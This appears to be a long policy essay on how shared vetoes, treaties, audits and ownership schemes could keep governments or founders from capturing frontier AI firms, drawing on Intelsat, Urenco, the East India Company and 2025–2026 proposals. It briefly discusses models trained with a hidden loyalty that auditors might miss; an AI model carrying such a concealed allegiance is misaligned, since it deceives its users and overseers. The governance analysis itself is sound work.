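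Auditors are useful only if neither ally can choose or dismiss them. One method would be to list nine qualified auditors, let the firm, the government and the opposition each strike out two, and pick one of the remaining three by lot. The law would fix the auditor's term and fee in advance. Neither ally could then choose a friendly auditor, though together they could strike out the four they feared most. The law would also have to provide for deadlock. In Hungary, for example, the new parliament left two of the opposition's three seats on the media council empty. If one side refused to take part, a judge could make the draw without it.

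## Would control by several governments dilute capture by one?

Most checks on a president depend on people whom he can eventually appoint, dismiss or outvote. A foreign government is harder for him to control. If three governments had to agree before an AI firm could publish a dangerous model or take on a new military use, someone who had captured one of them couldn't act alone. Either of the other two could veto the decision, and they would help most if they wanted different things.

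In the earlier example, officials had a 15% chance of wanting to misuse a firm's systems over ten years. Suppose each of three governments independently has that chance.

| Who must agree? | Chance that captured governments can force a bad decision | Chance that they can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 15% | 15% |
| Any two of three | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| All three | 0.3% | 38.6% |

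If each of three governments has an independent 15% chance of being captured, the chance that at least two are captured is 6.1% (3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³), and the chance that all three are is 0.3% (0.15³). But if all three must agree, a single captured government can block useful actions such as withdrawing a faulty model, and the chance that at least one is captured is 38.6% (1 − 0.85³). Unanimity therefore suits decisions to expand what an AI system may do, while shutting a system down needs a lower threshold, such as any two of three.

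Posner and Sykes (*Voting Rules in International Organizations*, 2014) think no common voting rule avoids this problem, because it is hard to let a group decide efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests.

### What if the governments fail together, or one ignores the vote?

Politics in one country often moves with politics in others. V-Dem's count of countries becoming less democratic has risen since 2005, which is hard to explain as coincidence. Suppose one decade in five is bad for democracy everywhere, and each government has a 55% chance of capture in a bad decade and 5% in an ordinary one. Each government's overall chance is still 15% (0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5%), but captures now tend to happen together. Compared with independent captures, the chance that at least two of the three governments are captured doubles to 12.1%, and the chance that all three are captured rises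 about tenfold, to 3.3%.

A vote also protects nobody if the losing government can ignore it. American companies own most of the machines that train and run frontier models. The US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If the host government has a 50% chance of being able to seize the data centres and do as it likes, the risk under unanimity is the average of 15% and 0.3%, or about 7.7%. With shared political trends as well, it is 9.2%. That is still lower than 15%, but most of the apparent reduction in risk is lost.

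The two weaknesses need different remedies. Choosing member governments with different politics makes it less likely that they will all fail at once, though they would find it harder to agree in the first place. Preventing the host from ignoring a vote requires physical arrangements, such as putting some of the machines in other countries.

### Intelsat, where the United States started with 60% of the votes

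Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide satellite network. The American telephone company AT&T had planned its own network in 1960, mainly to serve traffic between rich countries. The US government wanted a system that also covered poorer countries, to win influence there ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company with its shares split equally between telephone companies and the public. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

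In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's share of the votes followed its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from international telephone calls. The American share, held by COMSAT, started at 60.1%. It fell as other countries joined, but the agreements kept it from dropping below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without the United States.

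The United States needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision for two months but couldn't stop it if those three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

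The United States had more power over Intelsat than its votes alone gave it. COMSAT, the largest voter, also managed the satellites that the other members were supervising. The US government controlled all the rockets available to the members, and from 1965 it refused to launch communications satellites outside Intelsat. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

The members had promised to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system, and phased out COMSAT's management by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Competition from these systems, and then from fibre-optic cables, pushed prices down in the 1980s and 1990s. The end of the Cold War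 removed much of Washington's reason for supporting Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat prevented an AT&T monopoly and gave the allies a say in budgets and contracts, as well as access to the technology. It is weaker evidence about capture because no member government seems to have tried to turn the network against the others or against its own voters.

Sharing control with allies delayed the network surprisingly little. The first satellite was launched in 1965, eight months after the signing, and the network reached every continent in 1969. But COMSAT had ordered that satellite before the agreements existed, and Forethought thinks AT&T would probably have built an international network sooner, though not a worldwide one. The members moved fast because there were few of them, one could decide most things alone, and they postponed the hardest questions. Settling those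 questions took four years, during which the satellites kept operating under the interim terms.

### Urenco, where each of three governments has a veto

Gas centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty led to Urenco, a company that now enriches uranium for customers around the world.

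The treaty's text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee supervises the work. Each government has one representative with one vote, the chair rotates every year, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee's consent is necessary for:

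- exporting centrifuges or the material they produce beyond the three countries;
- passing on information or granting licences to outsiders;
- choosing sites for major plants;
- changing who takes part in the joint companies.

The committee can also issue directives that the companies must carry out, but only if all three governments agree. This power would be dangerous if one government held it alone, because that government could direct the firm. The unanimity rule instead gives each government something much closer to a veto.

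Almelo also limits what the partners may do with the technology, whoever is in power. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium, and the partners may not help any country without nuclear weapons to get them. Two of the three partners were such countries. Inspectors check the material. No partner may sell centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership, and a government that wants a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. After the treaty's first ten years, a government could withdraw with a year's notice, but the partners would still have to maintain the weapons ban and the safeguards. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists no termination.

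The vetoes have mattered in practice. In the late 1970s Dutch politicians held up a sale of Urenco's enriched uranium to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Britain and West Germany wanted to go ahead. The sale eventually went through with extra conditions.

But joint control did not protect the technology from theft. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to build its bomb. A committee that decides unanimously can refuse an export licence, but it can't stop an employee from copying designs. An AI project shared by several countries would have the same problem with its model weights, and it would have more sites to guard.

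Urenco's rules have also slowed it down. The treaty took sixteen months to come into force. Building a plant in the United States needed another agreement, signed in 1992, according to a later treaty text on the website of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive. The French company Areva announced a deal with Urenco in late 2003, but before it could use Urenco's centrifuges, France had to sign a treaty with the other three governments, and that treaty took effect on 1 July 2006. A delay of two and a half years is tolerable for a plant that will run for decades, but several generations of AI models would be released in that time. Bannink, in *URENCO 1970‒2020*, says that the company's first fifty years "did not go smoothly", though he attributes its more recent troubles to overcapacity and Germany's exit from nuclear power.

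### An Intelsat for AI

The most detailed plan for a shared AI project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), borrows from Intelsat and proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI, and its members would ban the training of frontier models for AI research anywhere else.

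| Who would own it? | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing", which have stopped frontier training | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes are proportional to ownership, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include releasing a model or its weights and setting the basic aims that developers train into it. Those aims should rule out loyalty to any one country or person, so the allies could object to an openly biased design, but they would need auditors to find hidden bias.

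The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so if they all agree they can carry a major decision without any other votes. If each founder had an independent 15% chance of capture, the chance that the United States and at least five other founders were all captured would be about 0.04%. For all other decisions, the risk is the 15% chance that the American government is captured.

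The main check on the United States is the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds without any ally. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. Yet the draft treaty in the paper's appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the condition about founders. The omission is probably an oversight in what Forethought calls work in progress, but a government could use it to bypass its allies.

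Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of those countries. Forethought isn't sure that splitting the weights is technically feasible. Even if it is, a model must be in usable form on the machines that run it, so the split would protect a stored model better than one in use.

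If each founding government had a switch that could shut everything down, there would be a 77% chance (1 − 0.85⁹) that at least one of them was captured. A captured government could then demand favours for not using its switch.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the main argument for involving several governments. If AI systems improve fast enough once they can do AI research, the first project to build AGI might become so much stronger than everyone else that it governed the world in practice. A company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government can step in. A single government has no one above it, but if several governments share the project and one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. According to the paper, this scenario makes shared control more attractive but doesn't settle whether it is best overall.

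Two of its other recommendations are relevant to capture. The first is fixed voting shares, because a country that could create digital citizens cheaply might otherwise multiply its votes. The second is that the founding terms expire, as Intelsat's did, so that members can write better ones later. Under the proposed treaty, they would expire no later than 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first.

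The expiry date may be the feature of Intelsat that would work least well for an AGI project. The allies got better terms in 1973 largely because America's technical lead had narrowed. When an AGI project's terms came up for renegotiation, the country hosting the machines might be stronger than ever and have less reason to give anything up. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such concessions if its dominance were growing.

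### Open Global Investment

A treaty takes years to negotiate. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) seeks some of the same protection without one. One or more ordinary companies, probably American, would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. A single country might own up to 20%, and even rivals such as China could invest. The host government would regulate the companies and could block an unsafe product, but would promise not to seize them, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders.

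Bostrom expects the protection to come from investors and from property law, which is older and better tested than any new international body. Influential shareholders would resist a government takeover because they would lose money. The company and the government would each hold real power, in what he calls "a kind of dual veto".

He also proposes spreading the data centres over several countries and adding a more careful kind of switch. Each of several countries would hold a digital key and use it to send regular signed messages, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to stay silent to stop the machines. A captured government acting alone could neither stop the machines nor keep them running, so it would have no control over them to sell.

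Foreigners can own shares in a firm without controlling it. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. He suggests using top-class shares as founder shares for "key parties". The 2026 listings moved SpaceX and Anthropic toward his model in one respect, since foreigners can buy the stock, but Elon Musk kept control of SpaceX, and Anthropic's co-founders and trustees kept control of Anthropic.

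Shareholders who would oppose nationalisation would usually also oppose a costly safety pause, and politicians might be among those shareholders, just as Donald Trump's accounts hold Intel shares. Promising not to seize a company also removes a threat that now restrains its founders. Bostrom's proposal therefore protects better against officials than against insiders, roughly the opposite of a treaty project.

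### How the voting rules compare

| Arrangement | Who votes? | What do the biggest decisions need? | Who can block them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | Member countries, by use | The United States plus 12.5%, sometimes 8.5% | The United States |
| Urenco | Three governments, equally | All three | Any of them |
| Forethought's project | Member countries, by ownership | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States |
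| Open Global Investment | Shareholders | Whatever the company's charter requires | The host government, as regulator, and any controlling shareholder |
| US–China draft treaty | The United States and China, at first | Both | Either |

The draft treaty in the last row, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrain AI development rather than run a project. Its technical body could act quickly, but the United States and China could each veto its actions. A captured government could use that veto to escape new restrictions.

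Other writers have suggested a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that an international project could share the high cost of computing and would have more legitimacy than a national one, especially if its members were accountable democracies from every region. It cites ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven members pay for, including the United States, China and Russia. ITER gives the European Union 45% of the votes and requires unanimity on many questions, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note whose author relied partly on language models. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could prevent espionage or keep pace with companies.

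### Objections and replies

Forethought's plan leaves most decisions with the United States, so a captured American government would still run the project from day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries a real say over only a few decisions secures most of the benefit, while making the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. Forethought's overview offers some evidence on feasibility, reporting that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted votes.

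The plan secures most of the benefit only if the list of major decisions includes the dangerous ones. A president who wanted to misuse the project might not need to release a model. He could give his own staff early access, or assign most of the computers to a secret task, and call either one routine. The list would have to include any use of the strongest models inside the project, and every founder would have to be able to read the records of that use.

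Officials might also use a shared project to avoid accountability to their own voters. A Dutch voter who disliked a decision could help replace only one of nine founding governments, and a minister could blame the other eight for one he had wanted himself. Security rules would keep much of the work secret. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not. Forethought replies that each country will demand checks because it fears domination by the others, and that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats.

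That reply holds when the threat is one ambitious leader. It is weaker when nine governments share an interest, such as watching their own citizens more closely, because none of them would lose by it. Shared projects guard against conflict between states better than they protect people from states in general, and only courts, journalists and opposition parties at home can provide that protection.

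Autocracies could join as well. Forethought's draft invites China as a non-founding member, and any country that followed the rules could buy votes. Supporters argue that a rival with a share of the profits has less reason to race, steal or attack, and that the founders would keep control of major decisions. Forethought's paper on world government opposes giving autocracies much formal power, and cites survey evidence for preferring a small group of democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, but only 31% did in the countries most likely to join such a project.

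Thirty-one per cent is not very reassuring, and a founding member could become an autocracy after joining. The draft lets members vote to reject new applicants, but its list of major decisions doesn't include expelling a founding member.

The most serious drawback may be the loss of competition. Forethought counts a monopoly as one of the project's main benefits, because a developer with no rival close behind could slow down at dangerous moments. But a monopoly has no rivals to expose a tampered model, which was part of Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging the West's projects. Inspectors from nine governments could partly replace those rivals, since each would have good reason to check the model for a hidden loyalty to one of the others. They would need their own experts and, like any auditor, access to the training data.

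Bostrom's model leaves the choice between monopoly and competition open, because it works with one company or many.

### What have governments offered?

As of late 2026, no government appears to have publicly offered another country a vote or a veto over a frontier AI firm. The United Nations has adopted only general principles. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a Global Digital Compact that countries adopted without a vote in September 2024, over the objections of Russia and several others, and three Security Council meetings on AI between July 2023 and April 2025, with no votes taken. Bostrom wrote in mid-2025 that no international body was running a frontier AI project.

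Europe has offered money more readily than control. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a €100 billion "CERN for AI" in July 2024, according to a Euractiv article that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites. Europe's plans for shared computing centres give members access to computers but no say over American firms. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum was still urging mid-sized countries to pool their computers, data and researchers and build a competitive model of their own. A successful model would give them something to bargain with but no veto in Washington.

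The Netherlands already has strong leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Forethought suggests that countries like this could form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Refusing to sell new machines would have little effect on chips already in American data centres, so the threat weakens as the United States accumulates them. Forethought describes such demands as "far outside the current realm of likelihood" unless governments come to believe that AGI is close.

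American policy in 2026 moved away from sharing control with other governments. The 5% plan that Sam Altman floated in July would give shares only to American public funds. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models, and the White House refused to let Anthropic widen access to another while European officials were pressing for it. America's allies were still asking to use the strongest models, a much smaller request than a vote on what happens to those models.

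## Which mixes of public and private checks have been tried or proposed?

For nearly 75 years, Britain controlled the East India Company through a mix of private management and government supervision. In 1783 the company ruled about thirty million people, collected seven million pounds a year from them and commanded sixty thousand soldiers. Few in Parliament wanted to leave its directors unsupervised, but members disagreed about whether ministers strong enough to control the company would use it for their own benefit.

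### The East India Company, 1783 to 1858

Parliament had started by giving the government a right to information. From 1773 the company had to send a minister copies of the political despatches it received from India. From 1781 it also had to send copies of those it wrote, and to obey orders about war and peace. According to Foster's *The India Board (1784-1858)* (1917), people soon felt this was ineffective.

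In 1782 the House of Commons told the East India Company's directors to recall two governors, Warren Hastings and William Hornby. The directors investigated for months and agreed to the recall, though seven of them protested. The shareholders then ordered them to drop the matter. Edmund Burke, who had helped to shape the government's plan for India, cited this in his *Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (1783) as evidence that the company could not reform itself. Historians have disputed many of his charges, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795 after a long impeachment.

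Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with Lord North, proposed to take the rule of India away from the East India Company. Seven commissioners would govern India, and nine assistants chosen from the larger shareholders would manage the company's trade. Parliament would name the first commissioners for four years, and the king would fill later vacancies.

Opponents said the bill would enrich the ministry. A young man with a post in India could come home rich, so whoever handed out the posts could reward many families. Fox's seven nominees were four of his own supporters, two of North's supporters and North's son, according to History Home's *The Fox-North Coalition (Portland's first ministry)*. Because their terms were fixed, the coalition's friends could keep running India even if it lost office at home.

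Burke asked whether a minister should appoint his opponents to carry out a reform they opposed. He said Britain would always have parties, and no reform would ever pass if its supporters first had to show that no party gained from it. He was right that a reform needs people who believe in it, but that doesn't explain why all seven had to come from one side.

Burke's argument about protection was stronger. A man who came home with a criminal fortune needed a minister to shield him from punishment, and could spend half a million pounds supporting that minister. Ministers could therefore gain influence over the company's employees without appointing any of them. They could gain influence over a founder whose firm is under investigation in the same way. Burke's remedy was to make the commissioners give public reasons whenever they took no action on a complaint.

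Burke also compared the commissioners to judges. Either House of Parliament could remove them, but nobody could have them "whispered out of their duty". Foster considers this the plan's most striking weakness, because no minister would have answered to Parliament for the commissioners' actions. The US Supreme Court's argument over whether a president may dismiss commissioners involves the same choice between independence and accountability.

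The Commons passed the bill by a large majority. George III, who detested the coalition, let it be known that he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it in December 1783, and he dismissed the government. Wilkinson, in *India Bill*, calls the fears about patronage exaggerated and blames the king's pressure for the defeat, while Foster thinks the king took advantage of real unpopularity.

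William Pitt, the next prime minister, divided the powers differently in 1784. The directors kept control of the company's trade and the right to hire and dismiss its staff. A Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, could read all the company's papers and had to approve every despatch that wasn't about trade. It could also rewrite these despatches, which in effect let officials direct the company. The king could dismiss the board's members at any time, so the government of the day was responsible for what they did.

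Burke had predicted that under any such arrangement the directors would "dwindle into clerks", the minister would leave everything to them, or, if both sides were active, there would be delay and confusion. The confusion did not occur. In 1832 the Board's assistant secretary told a parliamentary committee that disputes over its powers had been "very few indeed", though he had an obvious reason to describe the system as harmonious. Foster knows of only two disputes that the directors fought to the end, one of which, over payment for rice supplied to the army, lasted from 1808 to 1816. The courts sided with the Board in both, and the directors signed.

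Burke was closer to the truth about the clerks. Tate, in *The Home Government of India, 1834-53*, finds that the Board's president dominated and that the directors checked him with varying success. The directors kept some independence through their control of jobs. When they dismissed the governor of Madras, the Board could soften the wording of their censure but could not keep him in office.

Most of the Board's influence was informal. The law gave it fourteen days to return a draft, which was too short, so the company began sending drafts unofficially for comment first. In 1852 the company's secretary testified that more than half of these came back unaltered, and that the Board changed no more than 5% of the drafts later submitted officially. On those figures, the Board might have altered forty drafts in a hundred privately, mostly in small ways, and only five officially. As with U.S.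 Steel's golden share, a count of formal interventions would miss most of what officials did.

The fear that ministers would fill the Company with their friends did not come true either. *The Civil and Military Patronage of the East India Company, 1784-1858* (Bourne, 1977) concludes that the directors looked after their own families first, but otherwise handled appointments with "a surprising degree of disinterestedness and integrity". Pitt's division worked here because each side had something the other wanted and could not take.

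Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for about twenty years at a time and took something back at each of the last three renewals: the monopoly of trade with India in 1813, the rest of the company's trade in 1833, and control of civil service appointments in 1853. The company therefore had to persuade Parliament to let it keep its powers. An expiring veto over AI firms has the opposite effect, because a firm can escape it by waiting. Legislators could instead put the expiry date on something the firm needs, such as permission to supply the army.

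The people of India had no vote in either body. Pitt's Act declared that conquest was repugnant to the wishes of the British nation, but the company later conquered most of the subcontinent. Letters took months to arrive, so governors often acted first and explained afterwards. After the rebellion of 1857, the government abolished the company's rule and governed India directly. The double check had kept ministers and directors from taking each other's share of power, but neither had as strong a reason to protect anyone else. A president and a founder who each guard their own interests might do just as little to protect a chatbot's users.

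### OpenAI's conditions, 2025

OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary profit-making company gave two state officials a hold over it. Attorneys general enforce the law on charities, and OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could therefore have gone to court to stop the conversion. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on conditions. Delaware's included these:

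- the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits;
- the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds;
- OpenAI must give the attorney general notice of significant changes in how it is governed.

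The veto over releases is therefore private, and public officials make sure that nobody quietly abolishes it. This division is sensible because an attorney general who wanted a chatbot to treat him more favorably could not block its release, though he could still threaten to sue.

Voters in each state elect their attorney general, and no president can dismiss one. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. But a captured attorney general could threaten to reopen the settlement unless OpenAI did him a favour. Jennings and Bonta have already applied milder pressure for a good cause. In September 2025, while their review was still open, they wrote to OpenAI to demand better protection for children after reports linked its chatbot to deaths. OpenAI had a strong reason to listen because it needed their consent.

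A captured foundation would matter much more. Most of its directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board. Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year, including the chair of the safety committee, who may attend the company's board meetings. Two directors could raise concerns but couldn't outvote the rest. The committee's veto also covers releases, so it wouldn't stop a chief executive from misusing a model inside the company.

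The main objection to these conditions is that they depend on a nonprofit board, and when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, he returned within a week. The conditions also bind only OpenAI, because no other leading developer had a charity's assets to convert. The attorneys general could relax them without a legislature's approval.

### State audit laws

States have also begun to pass laws regulating frontier AI firms. These laws require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and the Illinois law, SB 315, also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). California has just created a process for validating AI auditors.

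Audits give the state a right to information, and officials who hold only that right have little to bargain with because they can't delay a release or dismiss an executive. The worst a captured state government could probably do is leak what it learned, or invent violations and fine the firm, and a court could review the fines. State audits are therefore among the safest checks to create if the main worry is capture by officials.

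Private auditors are a less reliable check on founders than on officials, and much depends on who picks the auditor. Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Suppose one AI auditor in five would overlook a problem to keep a client. If the state assigned auditors at random, a founder with something to hide would have a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. If he could choose and knew their reputations, he would almost always get one. State validation raises auditors' minimum competence, but it does not solve this problem unless it also removes lenient auditors.

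An audit without access to the training data would also probably miss a secret loyalty in a model, and a law that allowed such audits would let a founder advertise that the model had passed.

A president can't dismiss a governor or a state attorney general, but he can try to get state laws struck down. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could go further and override them all with a weaker federal law. States can therefore act independently of Washington only as far as Congress and the courts allow.

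### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to keep them from hacking;
- a company team that checks whether those controls work;
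- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The president called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), but no law enforces them. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced dates for carrying them out, CNA (2026) reports. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

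The four layers closely resemble the controls that American law has required for company accounts since 2002, after the Enron scandal. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's task force on AI, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. But the Accord has no equivalent of the public body that Congress set up to inspect auditors, or of the prison terms it set for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

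The companies appoint everyone in all four layers. At SpaceX, Elon Musk chooses most of the directors who would form the independent committee, and no one can remove him if the committee reports something alarming. Nvidia's board, which will also have to name a committee, reversed its decision on Jensen Huang in November after the president's officials lobbied its members. A hostile founder could sign the Accord, hire a lenient auditor and keep the report private.

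The Accord gives a hostile president no legal power, but it may give him an excuse to act against the firms. Its signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the firms' alleged coordination to slow development. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's four leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, so the same administration that encourages the firms to cooperate could prosecute them for it. Another leader, Emil Michael, raised the prospect of new export controls on uncooperative firms. Pressure of this kind can turn a voluntary standard into a condition of doing business without a vote in Congress.

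The Accord's defenders can fairly say that it was fast, and that auditors who start in December may find something before a statute could pass. Turning working controls into law would also be easier than inventing them. The Accord says that doing so may make sense "over time", and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles.

Clayton's task force is due to report around 1 February 2027. He told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Over the summer, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Incidents like this are a reason to make reports mandatory, and the reports would help most if they also went to someone outside the executive branch.

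### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most sweeping proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would take 50% of large AI companies' stock through a one-time tax and put the shares in a public fund. Commissioners would use the fund's votes to stop harmful decisions and promote helpful ones, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Altman later floated a 5% stake, which, unlike Sanders's plan, is not meant to give the public control.

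Seven commissioners would run the fund. Congress would supply a bipartisan list of names, the president would nominate from it and the Senate would confirm. No more than four could belong to one party. Apart from the chair and vice chair, each seat has a purpose:

- labour;
- fund management;
- AI safety;
- privacy;
- public safety.

This is an improvement on Fox's commission, which also had seven members, all from the government's side. But a president whose party held four of the seven seats would have a majority without anyone else's vote.

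Of the four current designs, only this one could end an entrenched founder's control. The tax would take shares "in exact proportion" to those outstanding, which suggests half of every class. Musk holds about 94% of the SpaceX shares whose holders can vote him out of his posts. If the new fund held half of that class and its shares kept their extra votes, his portion would fall to 47%, and the fund could remove him with the support of a few other holders. At Anthropic the founders' power rests on a single special share, and it isn't obvious how the tax could take half of it.

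The bill's published summary lists no terms of office or limits on removal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the commissioners even if the bill limited removal. The president could then leave the opposition's seats empty and rely on the remaining commissioners.

The earlier invented figures show how much the commission's independence from the president matters. Suppose insiders have a 10% chance of misusing a firm, and a commission able to dismiss them cuts this to 5%. If each of the seven commissioners had an independent 15% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least four were corrupt would be only 1.2%. The total risk of misuse by insiders or the commission would then be about 6%, down from 10%. But if the commissioners simply did what the president wanted, and he had a 15% chance of wanting to misuse the firms, the total would be about 19%. On these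 numbers, the bill would lower the risk only if the chance of the president controlling the commission were below about 29%.

It would also give all the rival firms the same owner, which would weaken their reasons to expose one another far more than a 5% stake would. A captured commission could press all of them to change their chatbots at the same time.

The money could also distort the commission's judgement. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, so the public's payments would have to come from company dividends. Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion and wants to spend 5% of that, or $350 billion, each year. Because the fund would own half of each firm, the firms would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year. Sanders admits that many AI firms make no profit yet. Commissioners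 who had promised every American about $1,000 might find it hard to vote to delay a profitable model.

Sanders responds that a few billionaires already make these decisions and nobody elected them. He wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no", which is a good reason to give the public a veto but a weaker reason to give it half the votes. If a fund's shares could vote only on a short list of dangerous decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, the public could still block those decisions, but a president's appointees could not use the fund to choose the directors.

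The bill has little chance of passing soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill. He likes the idea of public stakes, but he has shown no interest in giving them to commissioners from the other party.

### How the four designs compare

In the table, an independent appointer is someone who can put a person into the arrangement without the consent of the others.

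| | OpenAI conditions | State audit laws | White House Accord | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of right | Private veto over releases, with state oversight | Information | Information, mostly inside the firm | Ownership, with votes that can block or steer |
| Independent appointers | Three: voters in two states, and the foundation's board | Two if the firm hires its auditor: the state's voters and the firm | One: the firm | None acts alone: Congress lists, the president picks, the Senate confirms |
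| Openness to outsiders | Conditions are public, the committee's work mostly isn't | Depends on what the state publishes | No promise to publish audits | A public body, with members from more than one party |
| Expiry | None announced | Normally none | None, but a firm can walk away | None proposed |
| Worst case under a hostile president | Federal law overrides the states | Federal law or lawsuits end the audits | Officials turn "voluntary" standards into threats | He steers every leading firm through loyal commissioners |
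| Worst case under a hostile founder | He wins over the foundation's board | He picks a lenient auditor | He picks the auditor and the committee | He buys influence over commissioners, or delays the tax in court |

The designs that constrain founders least also give a president the least power to misuse. The Sanders bill constrains founders most, so it is the riskiest of the four in a president's hands. The OpenAI conditions come closest to avoiding this trade-off. They let people the president can't appoint stop a release, and let officials the founder can't appoint defend that arrangement. If the foundation's board overlapped less with the company's, the conditions would be a good model for other firms.

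None of the four has an expiry date that forces anyone to look at it again.

### Vetoes written into contracts

Forethought recommends spreading decision-making power in four ways. Strong boards and employees should keep a say in a firm's decisions, even after AI could replace the staff. Several firms should compete, and several countries should take part in AI development or its supply chain. Forethought prefers contracts between firms and governments that give each side real bargaining power, including a veto over the other's most dangerous projects and uses. It considers such contracts especially promising because they need no new law and would still address much of the risk of a coup.

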